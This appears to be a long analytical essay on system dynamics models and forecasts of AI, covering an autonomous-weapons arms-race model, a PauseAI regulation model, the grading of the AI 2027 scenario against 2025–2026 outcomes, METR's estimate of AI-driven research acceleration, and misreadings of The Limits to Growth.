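*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, models a hegemon and a rising nation that both acquire autonomous systems such as military drones. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) gives a shorter account of the model. The model starts from an older system dynamics version of Richardson's equations.

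Each nation has one stock of weapons under development and another of weapons in service. It estimates its rival's arsenal after a delay of three to nine months and with an error of up to 25%. It then multiplies the estimate by the margin of superiority it wants and orders new weapons to make up the difference between the result and its own arsenal. Procurement takes two to ten years.

Each nation's buying is a balancing loop, because it stops once the gap closes. But every purchase opens a new gap for the rival, so the two balancing loops together form a reinforcing loop. The desired margin also rises when the rival's weapons become more advanced, so a nation can provoke a response by building better weapons as well as more of them. Economic growth and scientific progress are external inputs, so a race in the model neither damages the economy nor speeds up AI research.

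Wilmes took the ranges for GDP and defence budgets from data on real countries. Delays, weapon lifetimes and the number of operators per weapon are estimates, based partly on discussions with Dutch defence experts. For technological progress, Wilmes adjusted an S-shaped curve until it behaved as expected. Some ranges are wide. The share of the military budget spent on autonomous systems, for example, can be anything from 0.1% to 90%.

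### What counts as a race

Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years, drawing the parameters at random from these ranges. A run counted as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of the runs met this condition, although the abstract of the 2024 paper suggests that most did. In 79% of these arms races, both nations increased their spending this fast.

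Arms races were more common when both nations reacted quickly, the rising nation started with small forces, and its AI improved rapidly. They intensified when the rising nation's weapons approached or overtook the hegemon's in quality. Wilmes used an algorithm to search for the parameter combinations that led to races, but the best description it found covered only about a quarter of the races.

The economy's role is also unclear. The 2024 abstract lists a strong hegemon economy among the conditions that prevent a race. In the thesis, however, the hegemon's economy grew faster than average in the runs with races, and slower than average only in the most extreme ones.

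Wilmes treated every value in a range as equally likely, so the 40% figure is not a probability. It also includes many implausible runs. In about two thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, which Wilmes classed as extreme. Without the extreme runs, races would make up only 15% to 18% of the total, depending on which of the thesis's figures is used. Wilmes kept these runs because the aim was to find the conditions for a race, not to predict its cost. But the conditions found this way are largely those that lead nations to implausible levels of spending.

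The threshold for counting as a race also matters. An increase of 50% in five years is 8.4% a year, so a nation that raised its defence share by 8% a year would never count as racing, even though the share would be ten times as high after 30 years. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could prevent races by persuading both sides to react more slowly. Slower reactions might only spread a race over more years until it falls below the threshold, so this advice would need evidence that the nations also end up with fewer weapons.

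### Regulation and sabotage

Wilmes tested two kinds of strategy. Under regulation, both nations agree to cap autonomy at level 5 of a ten-level scale, where a machine carries out its own suggestions only after a human approves them. Under sabotage, a nation restricts its rival's access to money, or to skilled scientists and critical components, once the rival catches up. Wilmes mentions export controls, propaganda about "killer robots" and even killing scientists as possible means. The winner is the nation with the higher product of weapon count and average weapon effectiveness after 30 years.

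| Strategy | Runs with a race | Races the hegemon wins | Other runs the hegemon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Cap once a nation exceeds level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% |
| Hegemon restricts rival's scientists and components | 35% | 18% | 54% |
| Hegemon restricts rival's funding | 14% | 54% | 68% |
| Hegemon restricts all of these | 10% | 87% | 85% |
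| Both nations restrict all of these | 0% | No races | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas conclude that regulation is bad for the hegemon because the hegemon then wins fewer races. But regulation also makes races rarer, and the hegemon does much better without a race. When the table's columns are combined, the hegemon wins about 40% of all runs with no strategy and between 36% and 40% with a cap, so a cap reduces its wins little or not at all. The text of the thesis gives a lower figure for the caps, about a third.

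This weakens one of the thesis's more striking claims, that mutual disarmament might not be desirable for the stronger side in an arms race. Wilmes took the results as evidence for this, although Donella Meadows, of the World3 team, had recommended mutual disarmament as a way out. Wilmes and van Waas also argue that a cap on quality makes races worse by forcing nations to compete on quantity, yet all three caps reduced the number of races.

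The success of sabotage follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Sabotage always works and costs nothing, and it can't start a war because the model doesn't include wars. It also cuts off a nation's money for weapons, which prevents the rise in spending that defines a race. Wilmes writes that the disappearance of races when both nations use sabotage "is to be expected", and the 2024 paper warns that the consequences outside the model could outweigh the benefits. The model's results are therefore not a good reason for governments to try sabotage.

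A similar problem affects the finding that the hegemon loses when it insists on human control. Wilmes models stricter ethics as more operators per weapon, with 0.5 to 10 for the hegemon and 0.01 to 2 for the rising nation. Operators cost money and the score rises with autonomy, so human control can only hurt a nation's result in the model. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a hegemon at a serious disadvantage might reconsider its standards. Before acting on this suggestion, a government should ask for a run of the model in which human control also has a benefit, such as fewer accidents or fewer attacks on the wrong target.

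### Loops without a simulation

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) covers everything a nation needs to run AI independently. In a simulation, the stocks would include AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. Chips go into cabinets and cabinets into data centres, whose total computing power determines how much national power the country gains from AI.

As AI grows, it needs more of each input, such as chips and electricity. A shortage leads to investment, which adds capacity after a delay and allows growth to continue. If the investment is too small, the shortage reduces demand instead. The delays differ between inputs. For example, a nation might double its chips every year, have enough electricity for twice its present stock, and need four years to build a power station. If it orders the station only when electricity runs short after one year, additional chips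 will be useless until year five.

Rivalry adds another set of links. A nation that feels threatened by its rival's AI may expand its own supply of these inputs or attack the rival's. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example of such an attack.

Clancy and Naugle expect AI resources and capabilities to follow S-shaped curves, but they drew these curves as hypotheses and did not calculate them. The loops alone don't determine the shape. In the earlier example, a delayed response was enough to make the developer's computing power overshoot. Their diagram contains several delays, so it is as compatible with overshoot as with an S-curve.

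Their supplement collects data for a future simulation, but a modeller could choose very different values for some of the inputs. Median training compute in their sample of AI models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.35-fold the year after. They also cite an estimate, based on hardware purchases, of 2.4-fold to 3-fold growth a year. Over five years, growth of 1.35-fold a year multiplies compute by 4.5, while 3-fold growth multiplies it by 243. They set the number of leading AI models needed to reach a new generation of capability "arbitrarily" at five.

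Clancy and Naugle leave out more efficient training methods, which are the main source of growth in models built on the research feedback equation. A planner can still use their diagram as a reminder that chips are useless without electricity, but can't use it to tell which shortage will come first, or whether a nation would gain more from building power stations or training engineers.

### A model of pausing AI

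Under its brief in *AI Safety Camp 11*, the AI Safety Camp model was to map the pathways to an international treaty pausing AI and provide strategic insights for the PauseAI movement and its allies, without assuming that such a treaty was the best possible measure. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described the finished model in June 2026 in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*.

The model has three layers. "Reality" covers AI development and the market for it, "perception" covers present harms and fears about future ones, and "response" covers activism, lobbying and regulation. Capabilities grow through a reinforcing loop in which better tools and more investment lead to further advances. Growing harms anger the public, and the resulting regulation slows development, which forms a balancing loop. Lobbying counteracts this loop, and a growing industry can spend more on it. Stronger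 AI helps safety research but also gives it more powerful systems to control.

All variables range from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The 0-to-1 scale keeps the equations simple but leaves the numbers without a clear meaning. Nobody can check whether today's regulation is 0.2 or 0.4, or whether 0.4 of regulation is enough for 0.4 of capability.

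At this scale, the model also treats major incidents as a continuous rate, so one disaster every ten years has the same average effect as a tenth of a disaster every year. A parliament, however, might pass a law after the disaster but ignore the same harm spread over ten years.

The numbers are mostly based on the builders' beliefs. The builders gathered research for and against each causal story, but they also corrected the model by reconsidering the logic behind any result they found implausible. Hughes had noticed the same habit among the world modellers who followed *The Limits to Growth*. This habit can catch mistakes, but it makes a plausible result poor evidence that the model is right. It could also lead builders to discard surprising findings like Forrester's about job training.

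WillPetillo and colleagues think their model is useful mainly because it makes the causal structure explicit. They treat the simulation mostly as a check on that structure's consistency and don't ask readers to trust its output. They found that writing each relation precisely exposed assumptions they had not noticed and made them less certain. This reasonably answers the charge that numbers create false confidence, at least for the people who build the model, but someone who only sees the graph doesn't go through that experience.

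Their main finding is that the path from an AI incident to regulation has many steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the pressure. If there are five steps and each passes on 80% of the concern it receives, 33% arrives at the end (0.8^5). Removing one step raises this to 41%. If all five steps remain but the public overreacts at one and passes on 150%, 61% arrives. The team therefore thinks that even a modest transparency law could matter if it helps governments respond much faster, and that anything that amplifies concern could matter more.

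The team has not yet done a sensitivity analysis because it lacked time and suitable tools. It says that results that depend on precise parameter values would indicate a modelling error, but one of its own smaller models shows that such sensitivity can also follow correctly from the equations.

### When regulation catches up

The smaller model asks when a limit can stop a process that feeds on itself. It has two stocks, a capacity C, such as AI capability, and a limiter L, such as regulation. WillPetillo and colleagues explain the rule in words, and the simplest equations that fit their explanation are

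dC/dt = a × (C − L)

dL/dt = k × (C − L)

The rate a measures how fast capacity grows from the part that the limiter doesn't yet restrain. The rate k measures how fast this gap produces new regulation. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, G = C − L:

dG/dt = (a − k) × G

If k is smaller than a, the gap grows exponentially, and so does capacity. If the two rates are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If k is larger, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off. These are the three outcomes the team reports. With C₀ and L₀ for the starting values, adding up all the growth that occurs while the gap closes gives the final level:

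ceiling = C₀ + a × (C₀ − L₀) / (k − a)

The team also reports that, for a given ratio of k to a, everything else changes only the scale of the graph. This is consistent with the equations, in which doubling both rates, for example, leaves the ceiling unchanged and halves the time taken to approach it.

The table below uses a = 0.5 per year, a starting capacity of 1 and no regulation at the start.

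| Response rate k | Capacity after 2 years | Capacity after 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 1.91 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 1.95 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 11.0 | None, growth in a straight line |
| 0.45 | 2.05 | 18.2 | None, exponential growth |

A small change in k has a large effect close to the threshold. Lowering k from 0.60 to 0.55 almost doubles the ceiling, and lowering it to 0.50 removes the ceiling altogether. Further from the threshold, raising k from 1.00 to 1.05 lowers the ceiling only from 2 to 1.9. Industrial capital in World3 is sensitive for the same reason, because its growth is also a small difference between two larger numbers.

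### Rates that nobody can measure

Suppose the true rates are a = 0.5 and k = 0.6, and a researcher can measure each to within 10%, which would be remarkably accurate for a political process. Then a could be from 0.45 to 0.55, and k from 0.54 to 0.66. The lowest ceiling within these ranges is 3.1. At the other extreme, k is smaller than a and there is no ceiling.

The error could determine whether regulation stops AI short of full general intelligence, which is 1 on the capability scale of 0 to 1. If capability starts at 0.1, a response rate k of 0.60 gives a ceiling of 0.6, well short of that level. Lowering k by only 8%, to 0.55, raises the ceiling to 1.1.

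Actual measurements would be much worse. To measure k, a researcher would need to express capability and regulation in the same unit, which doesn't exist, and then find out how much new regulation each unit of the gap produces in a year. More data wouldn't help quickly either, because the last four rows of the table are still within 8% of each other after two years.

The model can still separate two kinds of measure. A single law that adds to L narrows the gap once, while a permanent change in how governments respond raises k. If a is 0.5 and k is only 0.25, the gap doubles every 2.8 years, so a law that halves it postpones the growth by 2.8 years. World3's one-time improvements also only postponed growth. If k is larger than a, the same law halves all the growth that remains. Raising k can stop the growth, but only if k exceeds a, and nobody can tell how large an increase that would take.

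Even the condition that k must exceed a depends on the doubtful assumption that regulation responds to the present gap. If regulation responds to the gap as it was some time ago, then with a at 0.5 and k at 1.00, capacity settles only if the delay is shorter than about 1.2 years. With a longer delay, regulation keeps tightening after capacity has started to fall, then loosens too late, and the swings get larger each time. This supports the team's emphasis on fast government responses, but it also means the ratio of the two rates no longer determines the shape of the curve by itself.

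## AI forecasts compared with events

World3 took decades to test, but the AI Futures Project could grade its scenario *AI 2027* ten months after publishing it in April 2025, because it included predictions for that year. The group first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in its second assessment raised the estimate to 70% to 90%. In the third, it found that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The rise came partly from faster progress and partly from changes in what the group measured.

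### The first grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
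| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading US developer's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April 2025 and took six months to reach a level that it reached in two months in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

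The time horizon has two grades because the group had published a graph with an error in it. The real time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on that graph, which is the forecast readers saw. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. This second grade is a fair test of what the forecasters believed.

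Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software, was also behind the forecast, mainly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario appeared, a METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 had made experienced open-source developers slower. AI Futures Project told a reader that uplift in late 2025 was about where it had thought uplift was in early 2025. The group added that the grade was arguably too harsh, since uplift had grown a lot during the year.

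### How averaging changes the grade

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and different ways of averaging them gave 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which grew mostly as predicted. If all seven had a pace of exactly 100%, the other eight would have to average 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

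AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considers compute less central than other measures. This is a good reason, and the group chose the method that made its own scenario look less accurate. The group is most uncertain about how capable an AI system a given amount of compute can produce. Some of the compute grades are also uncertain. The group's best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but developers reveal too little for outsiders to be sure.

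The dates implied by the grade depend on which average is used. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing these times by the pace gives the following dates.

| Average | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average by category | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| Published overall figure | 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
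| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The same 15 results can therefore move the predicted start of the takeoff by 11 months. The division also assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow the later acceleration by the same factor. When the group instead used its own model, which includes slower future growth in compute and staff, the predicted takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

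### The August regrade

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. But they had also removed old predictions, including the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when the SWE-bench result was poor. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the rise alone doesn't show that progress had sped up.

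The forecasters' biggest error was about public opinion. The survey they used to measure how much AI mattered to the public showed no increase. But AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

The scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", also did badly. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute. Lifland and colleagues thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The predicted gap between Chinese and American AI was more accurate, at six months compared with about four on an index of benchmarks.

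### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The third assessment relies mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

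The public evidence is mostly a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

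METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from the report. A simple calculation gives the same result:

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

| Total speed-up | AI causes 50% of the acceleration | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
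| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

METR's speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario, even though the scenario reaches an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The scenario's figure covers only software research, while METR's covers overall progress, which also depends on training compute. If training compute used to contribute between a third and a half of progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast as before to raise the overall speed-up to 1.7.

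Research uplift had been one of the scenario's weaker categories in February, and in August its pace was still much lower than the others'. Three months later, a related measure was the group's main reason for thinking the scenario was too slow. Actual progress may explain much of this change, but such a large reversal also shows that nobody had been able to measure uplift well.

Measuring how much AI speeds up developers is becoming harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its randomised trials as no longer reliable, partly because many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much a developer gets done.

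### How much of the evidence was public

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. It also reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, but the redactions prevent them from checking the main grounds for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI.

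The redactions also limited what the public knew earlier. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher value as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

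Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. An outsider who carefully compared a forecast with only the public data could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

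### Rival explanations for the speed-up

Faster progress alone does not show that AI is causing it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did very little AI research. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at about that time. METR thought that causes other than AI probably also played a large part in the new acceleration that began in late 2025.

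METR confidently ruled out faster growth of training compute as the explanation. But *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR did not rule out more compute for experiments. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no additional help from AI.

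Another way to check the 80% is to ask how much more productive researchers would have to be. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress, which requires software to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress speeds up only with the square root of labour, so research labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

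In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and doubts that its employees would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of only 1.3 times for each researcher and about 1.1 times for overall progress. These figures measure the gain over GPT-5.2, not over working without AI, so they probably understate the total speed-up from AI. OpenAI may also benefit less from AI than Anthropic does.

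If this effect of about 1.1 multiplies with the 1.24 from extra experimental compute, the combined speed-up is about 1.4. That would explain METR's figure for all developers together, but not the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli also expects the real effect of AI to be somewhat larger than the survey implies. AI has probably started to speed up AI research noticeably, but the public evidence isn't enough to establish by how much.

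### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The forecasters have moved their dates in both directions since publishing the scenario. The first four rows below give their median dates for the full automation of coding. The first row is for a "superhuman coder", which has a slightly stricter definition than the Automated Coder.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Not given | 2030 |
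| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

During 2025 the forecast dates moved later, mainly because of the group's new model. In April 2026 they moved earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in time horizons and the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after release. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automation sooner than they did.

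In August, Kokotajlo supplemented the model with the grading of *AI 2027*. In that grading, a pace of 75% implied full automation of coding in mid-2027, so he moved his date one month earlier. Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in April 2025, when his model gave December 2028 and he chose 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

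The November forecast suggests that the unknown mistakes had made the model too slow. The forecast is for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Less than three months later, mostly because of METR's report, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027.

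Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, the AI Futures Model gave a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, the model badly failed an early test by predicting progress that was too slow. If the estimate is too high, the model may have been reasonable and the new dates may be too early. The forecasters mostly accepted the estimate and looked for ways to adjust.

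| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's trend in automated research tasks continues | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported labour uplift continues | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from keeping the model and discarding the runs that don't match METR's figure. In the few runs that remain, research speeds up unusually early, so full automation tends to come early too. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later. But discarding runs can't add a relation missing from the equations, and Lifland and colleagues came to no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

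### How other forecasters did

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. The analysis is not a fully independent check on *AI 2027*, because AI Futures Project helped to write it. Most participants also found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of its organiser, AI Digest, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

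| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
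| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were good for most benchmarks but much worse for the effects of AI on the world. The revenue error was only partly due to an outdated starting figure in the survey. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Like *AI 2027*, the participants overestimated how much the public would worry.

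People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Accurate forecasts of these scores are therefore little evidence for either view. Forecasters who expect a takeoff and those who expect a long plateau can agree on next year's scores, just as exponential and S-shaped curves agree in their early years.

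In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares a wider range of forecasts, including his own, with results up to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
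| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though progress on most measures was slower than in the scenario. Its revenue forecast of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, as Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

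These misses are not independent, because a single wrong guess about the trend could produce errors on many benchmarks at once. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then. Faster capabilities had not yet produced the wider changes that many takeoff scenarios include.

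### Which claims events have tested

By late 2026, forecasters had good evidence on compute, revenue and benchmark scores, and their first substantial evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. But a takeoff depends on a feedback loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

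METR's report is most informative about the link from capability to labour, which Davidson now considers much stronger than before. If AI labour has already doubled the speed of progress, scarce compute can't be as severe a limit as some economists have argued. It could still become a limit later, once developers have even more AI labour but not enough chips for their experiments. Davidson therefore became much more confident in early automation of AI research, but only moderately more confident in an explosion afterwards.

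Tadepalli also notes that even if AI surpasses people at AI research in 2027, it may need data from other fields before it can do everything else, and collecting such data takes time. AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. METR's report covers only AI research, so it offers no evidence on the step from there to other fields. World3's record has the same limitation, because the data cover the growth it projected but not the collapse.

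Forecasts of how rivals would react have hardly been tested either. China's predicted response had not occurred by August 2026, so the scenario was wrong, though perhaps only about the timing. The small lead among American developers also counts against the idea that the first company to automate research will leave the others behind. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind caught up on benchmarks in late 2026, although its internal models had seemed weaker than its rivals'. But a company whose public models match its rivals' may still be behind in its unreleased ones.

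Since August, Lifland and colleagues have assumed in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They admit that they had been unclear about this before, when some of them assumed it and others had not thought about it much. If companies or governments now impose waiting periods and superhuman AI researchers don't arrive in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the waiting periods delayed them.

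## How scenarios come to be read as predictions

To grade a forecast, we have to know what it predicted, and people have disagreed for fifty years about what *The Limits to Growth* predicted. The book said that its computer runs were not predictions, but many critics remember it predicting that oil and metals would run out by about 1990. *AI 2027* did set out to predict, but many readers took the year in its title as more certain than its authors did.

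### Claims and caveats in the 1972 book

Meadows and colleagues left the numbers off the vertical axes of World3's graphs and wrote that the exact timing of events in the standard run was not meaningful. They also warned that the graphs are not exact predictions, but this warning comes about 70 pages after their conclusions, where they call a sudden decline in population and industry the "most probable result" if growth trends continue unchanged. Later they write that without a major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

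These are conditional forecasts. If growth continued past 2072 without a major change, the second forecast would be wrong. But it is hard to decide whether a major change has occurred. New technology alone would not be enough of a change to save growth, since the 1972 runs that assumed better technology also ended in collapse. Meadows and colleagues didn't define how much social change would count as major, however, so a defender could explain continued growth by pointing to almost any reform.

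The launch of *The Limits to Growth* drew more attention to the book's conclusion than to the condition attached to it. Hecox reports that the publisher, Potomac Associates, hired a public relations firm and arranged a symposium for 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Forrester's book on World2 had essentially the same structure and conclusions but no such campaign, and it reached few people. Hecox found that very few early reactions to *The Limits to Growth* came from a careful reading. Most relied on the publicity and on what people said at the symposium.

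Readers also could not check the equations, because the technical report came out more than two and a half years after the book. Until then, only a few groups of critics had seen drafts.

### Resources that were due to run out

The claim about exhausted resources comes from a table that World3 did not produce. Meadows and colleagues took known reserves and consumption from the US Bureau of Mines, and calculated how long the reserves would last if consumption kept growing at a steady rate r:

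years = ln(1 + r × s) / r

Here s is the number of years the reserves would last at constant use. For oil, s was 31 and r was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. A second calculation, using five times the known reserves, gave 50 years.

In *Forbes* in 1989, the journalist Ronald Bailey presented the first set of results as predictions. *Cassandra's curse* (Bardi, 2011) quotes the dates, which come from adding the table's figures to 1972, although by this method the date for natural gas should be 1994.

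| Resource | Years until known reserves run out | Bailey's date | Date with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 9 | 1981 | 2001 |
| Mercury | 13 | 1985 | 2013 |
| Tin | 15 | 1987 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 18 | 1990 | 2022 |
| Oil | 20 | 1992 | 2022 |
| Copper | 21 | 1993 | 2020 |
| Lead | 21 | 1993 | 2036 |
| Natural gas | 22 | 1993 | 2021 |

Meadows and colleagues did not expect the resources to run out on these dates. World3 starts from a 250-year supply, so no run exhausts its resources by 1990. They also warned that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, such as prices, mining technology and substitutes. But they called the result the "probable lifetime" of each resource if consumption kept growing, and a hurried reader could easily miss the condition.

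Known reserves are a poor guide to how much of a resource exists, because companies have little reason to look for deposits they won't need for decades. Bailey makes this point himself in *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* (Reason, 2012). By then the world had used almost 1 trillion barrels of oil since 1972 and still had known reserves of about 1.2 trillion. Together that is 4.8 times the 1972 reserves, close to the assumption of five times. Growth of 3.9% a year would have used up about 1.4 trillion barrels, so consumption had grown more slowly than that. Bailey still wrongly attributed the figures to the computer model.

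Bardi traces the claim back to a New York Times review by three economists in 1972, and forward to Stavins's comments on Nordhaus's 1992 paper. Bardi says Stavins copied Bailey, but this is doubtful because Stavins's list includes silver, which is missing from the sentence Bardi quotes from Bailey. Although Bardi defends the book, he also misreads the table, naming the wrong column as the source of the dates.

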